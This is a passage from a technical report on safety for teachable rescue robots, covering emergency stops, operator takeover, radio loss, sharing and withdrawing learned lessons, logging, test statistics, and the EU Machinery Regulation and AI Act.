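Most filters treat stopping as the safe fallback, but an emergency stop can work in several ways. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes three stop categories from the machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it stops but keeps its power.

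Cutting power to a factory arm is usually harmless, but a humanoid without power falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid must keep actively balancing to stop, and that nobody can yet certify this balancing response under the usual standards. Whether it can stop safely also depends on what it is doing at the time. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore trains a network in simulation to recognise the states from which a stop will work.

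*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a robot that, when told to stop, estimates whether it can still come to a stable stand. If it can't, it falls in a controlled way. In simulation, stopping succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500.

The load also affects how early a robot must start braking. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the water's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. A filter that calculates the braking distance for an empty robot would intervene too late for the gentler stop.

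This research deals mainly with factories and households. A tracked rescue robot is unlikely to fall over when it stops, but stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. In a burning building, it may block the only exit or stand in the heat until its electronics fail. Under an unstable ceiling, waiting may be riskier than driving on. If the robot is supporting a beam, cutting the power could drop the beam on somebody.

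*Physical AI* describes a "fallback ladder", an ordered list of responses that don't rely on the component that has failed. A filter might first correct the command, then slow the robot, then brake, and finally cut the power. A rescue team should add a retreat to this list. The operator could mark waiting places on the way in, such as a wide part of the hallway with an intact ceiling, and the robot would go back to the last one unless the route had become impassable. If the robot is holding something up, it should stay in place and call for help.

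### When a person should take over

Few operators can watch every movement, so the robot should ask for help itself. *Physical AI* reports a study of ThriftyDAgger, a method that lets a robot decide when to ask a person for help. Ten participants supervised simulated robots inserting pegs while also playing a memory game. Both the robots and the people did better at their tasks than with the next-best methods, and intervening was less work for the people. A memory game is much less demanding than a rescue, but the operator's attention is limited in both.

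Besides cases where rules conflict or an action can't be undone, a person seems to be needed when the filter has blocked all useful movements and the planner can't find another route. The same applies when the robot moves differently from what its model predicts, for example because its tracks are slipping.

The robot should reach a stable position before the handover if it can. Otherwise, at 1.2 m/s, it would travel 3.6 metres in the three seconds an operator might need to understand the video. After the intervention, the robot has to check the preconditions again before resuming its old plan because, as *Physical AI* notes, reaching a safe state doesn't mean that the rest of the task is still possible. For example, the door it was heading for may now be blocked.

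The filter should normally stay active under remote control, because a tired operator can also drive the robot into someone. But the operator sometimes has to override it. For example, a robot that must stay half a metre from every person can't hand a radio to an injured person. The commander should be able to lift that limit for that person only and keep all the others. Switching off the whole filter would be quicker, but it would also remove other limits, such as one that applies to a gas bottle next to the victim.

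### When the radio link fails

A filter has to run on the robot, because otherwise even a brief loss of connection could leave the robot unprotected. Limits already in force can stay in force without a connection, but new ones can't arrive by radio. Feng and colleagues' filter also couldn't translate a warning shouted to the robot inside the building, because it relies on GPT-4o, which needs a connection.

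The most urgent problem when a remotely controlled robot loses its signal is that it may keep following the last command. If that command was "forward", the robot keeps driving with no one controlling it. Commands should therefore expire after a fraction of a second without a new signal, and the robot should then slow down and switch to its fallback. A weak link can be more dangerous than none. If the video arrives one second late, a robot driving at 0.5 m/s is half a metre ahead of where the operator sees it, so the filter should lower the speed limit as the delay grows.

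A robot that loses its signal while working independently can finish looking around a room and then drive back to the last place where it had a signal. The team has to agree on this before the mission and set a return time, so that nobody goes in after the robot too early.

Going back can also be the wrong choice. If fire has reached the hallway, the robot has to wait or look for another way out. If it is leading a survivor, leaving that person behind to restore the connection would defeat the purpose of the mission. The commander can set such priorities in advance but can't foresee every situation, which is a good reason to send a robot beyond radio range only with skills whose failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

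## Keeping, sharing and approving what was learned

When a search ends, the robot still has everything its instructors taught it, including lessons that may soon be false. In the closed-door experiment, pushing worked only because the fire alarm had unlatched the doors. Once somebody resets the alarm, pushing will no longer work, even in the same building.

### What to do with a lesson after the mission

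The team can delete a lesson, keep it for one place, keep it for general use or pass it to other robots.

| Option | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Details about an injured person | Somebody may have to teach it again |
| Keep it for this place | "The floor in room 4 is weak" | The building changes before the robot returns |
| Keep it for general use | What a medkit looks like | It doesn't hold everywhere |
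| Pass it to other robots | Lessons that have worked in several places | All the robots make the same mistake |

The robot stored the door lesson without the alarm as a condition, so none of these options suits it. Keeping the lesson unchanged would mislead the robot, but deleting it would lose knowledge that could help wherever an alarm unlatches the doors.

It would be better to add the missing reason, so that the precondition becomes "the door is closed and the alarm has unlatched it". The robot could then use the lesson in other buildings, provided it can check the alarm or ask somebody. Instructors rarely mention such reasons during a mission, but the team could ask afterwards why each lesson worked and whether it would work at another place and time.

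The robot's record of successes can also mislead it. Suppose DIARC starts from its default value of 0.5 for the push and counts it as five earlier attempts, as it seemed to do with the dancing robot. After 12 successful pushes, the estimate is:

(5 × 0.5 + 12) / (5 + 12) = 0.85

If all the doors in the next building are latched, the robot's estimate of its success rate will still start at 85%. It would have to fail 41 times before the estimate dropped to 25%, the level at which teaching stopped saving time in the earlier example. The robot should therefore start a new record for each building, even if it keeps the lesson.

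A sensible default is to suspend all new lessons at the end of a mission until somebody has reviewed them. The review takes a few minutes at the fire station, where it does not delay a rescue.

### How one robot teaches another

*Systems and methods enabling online one-shot learning and generalization by intelligent systems*, a 2023 US patent from the Trustees of Tufts College, describes how robots can share what a person has taught one of them. Its inventors, Matthias Scheutz and Evan Krause, also worked on the medkit experiment. The robot stores each lesson as a script, a readable file that can refer to other scripts. For example, the script for "medkit" may refer to one that defines "on top".

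Sharing a script involves these steps:

1. The robot goes through the script and everything it refers to.
2. It asks the other robots which of these parts they already have and makes a list of what each one is missing.
3. It sends the missing parts directly, through another robot that acts as a relay, or through an online store. If there is no data connection, the robots can explain the lesson to each other in simple language.
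4. It checks that the names in the scripts don't clash with names the other robots already use.
5. The receiving robot goes through the script again to check that nothing is missing.

The robots don't need identical bodies to share a script. In the patent's example, an instructor explains how to pick up a medkit: move the hand into the handle with the palm facing up, grasp the handle and lift. The script stores the position the hand must reach, and each robot plans its own movement to get there. A recording of the first robot's arm movements would be less useful to a robot with a different arm.

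The robot can also widen a lesson by itself. The steps for picking up the medkit involve only its handle, so the robot may apply them to anything with a handle, such as a suitcase or a mug. This saves a lot of teaching, but the steps may not suit a suitcase wedged under a beam, or a door, which also has a handle.

The first step can leave out safety rules. In the same example, the instructor also teaches the robot never to pick up a medkit unless there is a medical emergency. This rule refers to picking up, but the script for picking up doesn't refer to the rule, so a robot that shares only the script will probably leave the rule out. Similarly, a second robot could learn to push doors without learning that it mustn't push hot ones. The sender should therefore also search for rules that mention the skill and send them too.

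The patent's sharing procedure checks whether a lesson has arrived complete and with consistent names, but not whether it is true where the receiving robot is working.

### Sharing a mistake

Suppose ten robots each search 12 rooms, with the same invented times as before. Without teaching, each robot would take 48 minutes. If the push works on 70% of the doors, one shared lesson would save 213 minutes of robot time in total. Teaching each robot separately would save 186 minutes, because each lesson takes three minutes.

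If the lesson is wrong and every push fails, the losses grow too. The table is again based on the assumption that one failed push in 50 injures someone.

| Use of the wrong lesson | Failed pushes | Time lost | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot tries 12 doors | 12 | 15 min | 22% |
| Ten robots try 12 doors each | 120 | 123 min | 91% |
| Ten robots give up after two failures each | 20 | 23 min | 33% |
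| One robot tries two doors before sharing the lesson | 2 | 5 min | 4% |

Trying the lesson on one robot first prevents most of the harm. The robots should also share their failures, so that the second robot doesn't have to learn by trial that the doors are latched.

Sharing also makes a mistake harder to notice. If one lesson in ten is wrong and ten instructors each teach one robot, on average one robot learns something wrong and behaves differently from the other nine. If all ten robots share a single lesson, the average is still one, but either all of them are right or all are wrong. When all are wrong, no robot behaves differently enough from the others to make anyone suspicious.

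### Taking a lesson back

A person can find, correct or delete a lesson that is stored as a readable rule. Scheutz writes in *Learning Tasks and Missions from Natural Language Instructions in One Shot* that authorised users can change his company's software while it is running and that the software can report its knowledge. This is the company's description of its own product, and it includes no test results.

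Deleting a lesson can affect other things the robot has stored, even when the lesson is readable. If somebody deletes the definition of "handle", the description of a medkit that depends on that definition no longer works. The robot may also have used a rule about pushing doors open to mark room 3 as reachable, and this mark stays on the map after the rule is deleted. Before deleting a lesson, the robot should look for everything that refers to it or follows from it.

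A change to a neural network's weights is harder to undo. Suppose a network with weights W₀ learns lesson A and then lesson B:

W = W₀ + Δ_A + Δ_B

Here, Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes that lessons A and B made to the weights. Subtracting Δ_A doesn't give the network that training on B alone would have produced, because the training for B started from weights that A had already changed. The team can remove A completely by restoring a saved copy of W₀, but it then has to teach B again.

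After a correction, the team has to test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone and whether the robot can still do everything else, because nobody can check this by reading the weights. It therefore makes sense to save a copy of the weights before each lesson, or to store what the robot learns in a separate, removable file. A recorded demonstration, like those in the 1,000-task study, is already such a file.

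If a lesson turns out to be wrong after it has spread, the team has to withdraw it from every robot and online store that received it. A robot that is switched off or out of radio range won't get the withdrawal message. Each lesson should therefore have an identification number and, unless somebody has approved it permanently, an expiry date. With a 24-hour limit, a robot that misses the message still stops using the lesson by the next day.

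### What the log should contain

Every lesson needs a log entry. If a robot injures somebody while pushing a door, investigators have to find out whether the instructor gave bad advice, the robot misunderstood it, or the door was different from the one in the lesson.

| Entry | Example | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Operator 2, allowed to teach movements | Whether this person had the authority |
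| Words | Sound recording and transcript | Whether the robot misheard |
| Interpretation | Before: door closed. After: robot in the room | Whether a condition got lost |
| Checks | Operator confirmed the lesson; no test in simulation | Which precautions the team skipped |
| Use | 14:32, door 3, pushed at 0.2 m/s | Whether the situation matched the lesson |
| Outcome | Door didn't move; robot stopped after 4 seconds | Whether the robot noticed the failure |

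Leaving out the instructor's words would make two different errors look the same. If the precondition "the door is closed" is missing, the instructor may have forgotten it, or the parser may have dropped it because it failed to handle an "uh" in the instruction, and only the recording can show which happened.

The log should also show which robots received the lesson and which software version they were running. The robot should write the entry before it acts and send a short copy by radio if possible, since it may not come out of the building. The learning software must not be able to change old entries.

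Such a log may contain the voices and medical details of injured people. The team should decide beforehand who may listen to the recordings and when to delete them. Deleting a lesson from the robot shouldn't automatically delete its log entry, because the lesson may already have caused an accident.

### How many lessons would a test need?

A log helps after an accident, but a fire service has to decide whether to use the robot before the first mission. It can test the skills the robot has on delivery, but not those instructors will teach later. At best, it can test many lessons and estimate how often future ones will go wrong.

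Krause and colleagues left open how many pairs of instructions and objects would show that their method generalises. They suggested that a thorough evaluation would need different, carefully selected interactions and contexts, each testing an important aspect of one-shot learning.

Statistics can provide a minimum. Suppose the robot completes n independent test lessons without breaking a safety limit. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

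(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For larger tests, the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to lessons that the robot fails to learn. The three successful objects in the medkit experiment are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. After 60 trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 5%.

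To show that fewer than one lesson in 1,000 leads to a violation, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the total needed rises to about 4,700. At four minutes per trial, 3,000 trials take 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. This is slow but possible, although the team may have to start again when the manufacturer changes the parser or the detectors.

The trials must also be independent. If a robot learns one medkit and finds it in 60 positions, this tests its vision 60 times but its learning only once. The same problem is less obvious when several lessons come from one instructor. Suppose ten people teach six lessons each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

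1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5

This leaves the equivalent of 17 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from about 5% to roughly 16%. Having 60 people teach one lesson each would be better.

Above all, the result applies only to lessons like those in the test. Suppose 95% of real lessons concern ordinary doors and furniture, and the other 5% concern damaged structures that the test left out. Even after 3,000 clean trials with ordinary objects, the robot could go wrong every time it learns about a damaged structure. Its overall violation rate could then still be about 5%:

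0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051

A useful test needs instructions from rescuers under stress, with radio noise, unfamiliar objects and incomplete explanations. If the fire service wants a separate guarantee for each of ten kinds of lesson, it needs ten times as many trials.

### Approving the limits and the teaching process

The fire service could instead approve the parts of the robot that stay the same, such as the safety filter, the basic rules and the procedure for accepting a lesson. Any skill an instructor adds later has to comply with them.

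The approval for pushing doors might cover pushes of up to 100 newtons at no more than 0.2 m/s, but only on doors the robot has measured as cool and after an authorised person has confirmed the lesson. The instructor could then teach the robot to push a new type of door without another approval. Levering a door open with a steel bar would fall outside these limits, so the robot would have to refuse the lesson or leave the work to a person.

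Fixed limits are also much easier to test. A computer can send the filter thousands of random or deliberately dangerous commands in simulation, without an instructor, and the team doesn't have to repeat this test whenever the robot learns something. Testing the teaching process takes more work, because people have to try to teach the robot things it shouldn't accept. These tests should include unauthorised instructors, contradictory lessons and lessons that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

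This approach can show that the robot stays within its limits, but not that the limits cover every danger. A push of 50 newtons may be harmless to a person in front of the robot but still bring down a damaged wall. The approval also doesn't show that the robot learns anything useful, since a robot that refuses every lesson would pass. A fire service probably needs both approval of the limits and a smaller test with realistic lessons.

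### The EU Machinery Regulation

A similar idea will become law for many robots in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Robots lawfully on the market under the old directive before that date can stay on sale.

In the introduction to the Regulation, the European Union mentions machinery that can learn new actions while working on defined tasks in structured environments. It expects later machines to work in unstructured environments, such as construction sites. A damaged building is even less structured than a construction site.

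The Regulation's most important requirements concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Since the phrase includes logic as well as behaviour, it could cover a robot that learns readable rules as well as one that retrains a neural network.

| Requirement | Consequence for teaching |
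|---|---|
| The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space" | The manufacturer has to define in advance what instructors may add |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, including during learning | A lesson must not weaken the safety filter |
| People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | The robot needs a way to stop, change and remove what it has learned |
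| The machine must be able to record safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year | The log has to cover the filter's decisions |
| A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years | Updates to the filter need their own history |

The five-year log and the ban on hazardous changes apply to all control systems within the Regulation's scope. The other three requirements apply specifically to self-evolving machines.

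Records must be kept for the two periods only so that an authority can be shown, on request, that the machine complies. The law doesn't require a full record of how somebody taught the robot to recognise a medkit, but a rescue team needs that more detailed log for its own investigations.

The requirement to allow correction at all times is difficult to meet for a robot without a radio link. If it means that somebody must be able to reach the robot at every moment, the robot could hardly work alone in a basement. A manufacturer might argue that an automatic return or stop is enough, but the text leaves this open.

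The rules on changing settings also affect the commander who wants to lift the half-metre limit so that the robot can hand a radio to an injured person. The Regulation allows a separate operating mode with a protective device switched off, but hazardous functions may then run only under reduced-risk conditions and while somebody keeps operating the control. If these conditions can't all be met, other protective measures must make the area safe. The manufacturer could therefore provide a slow handover mode that works only while the operator holds down a button.

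### When a lesson becomes a modification

Under the Regulation, the manufacturer must assess the risks before selling the robot, including foreseeable hazards from the way its behaviour is meant to develop. For a teachable robot, this assessment must cover teaching. The manufacturer should consider what could happen if an instructor teaches the robot to push, pull or lift unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't have to predict every lesson.

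A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing one. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength. Anyone who makes such a change has to have the robot's conformity assessed again before putting it into service.

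Teaching the robot to push another type of door would rarely meet all these conditions. But if a fire service taught a small robot to lift beams, which the manufacturer never intended, and the robot then needed a counterweight to avoid tipping over, this could be a substantial modification. It would then need a new assessment, which nobody can carry out by radio during a mission.

The Regulation also provides for stricter assessment of safety components, and of systems built into a machine, that have self-evolving behaviour, use machine learning and perform a safety function. A safety filter that keeps learning what counts as dangerous would probably fall into this category. Keeping the filter fixed and letting only the skills change would probably avoid it. The wording is less clear about a filter that learns only at the factory.

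### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns next. For example, a robot might avoid certain rooms because of an early mistake and so never collect evidence that they are safe.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider defined them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Such a description could be "The robot may learn new doors within these limits on force and speed", but "The robot may learn anything useful" would be far too vague.

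For machinery, however, these rules no longer apply directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Only a few general provisions of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machinery. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, points out that manufacturers therefore don't, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

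The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems (including the rule on feedback loops) and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The article on changes fixed in advance isn't on the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect. The Machinery Regulation may have much the same effect, because its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But the definition doesn't specify how precisely the manufacturer must describe future lessons. This could decide whether a teachable robot is practical, since a narrow description would exclude most surprises and a broad one would be hard to assess.

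### Which rules apply to rescue robots

The Machinery Regulation has no general exemption for fire services or civil protection. A ground robot sold to a fire service in the EU therefore normally falls under it. The exceptions depend on what the manufacturer designed the robot for:

- **Police and military robots** are exempt if they were specially designed for those purposes. An ordinary rescue robot doesn't become exempt just because a police force buys it.
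- **Research robots** are exempt only if they were specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A university that takes a prototype into a real collapsed building probably can't rely on this exemption.
- **Robots for nuclear installations** are exempt if complying with the Regulation could undermine the installation's nuclear safety.
- **Drones** may fall under aviation law instead.

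A fire service that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties as a company.

Some software on a rescue robot could still fall directly under the AI Act. The Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and a robot that ranks injured people by urgency might be one of them. The rules for these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules earlier.

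Technical standards are supposed to turn these general requirements into tests manufacturers can carry out. The AI Act's high-risk rules were postponed partly because these standards were late. Until standards for high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding requirements.

A certificate that names a robot standard doesn't by itself show that anyone has assessed the teaching of new skills. Before buying, a fire service should ask whether the assessment covered only the skills the robot had on delivery or also the ones it can learn later. It should also ask which lessons the manufacturer foresaw and who has to reassess the robot if an instructor goes beyond them.
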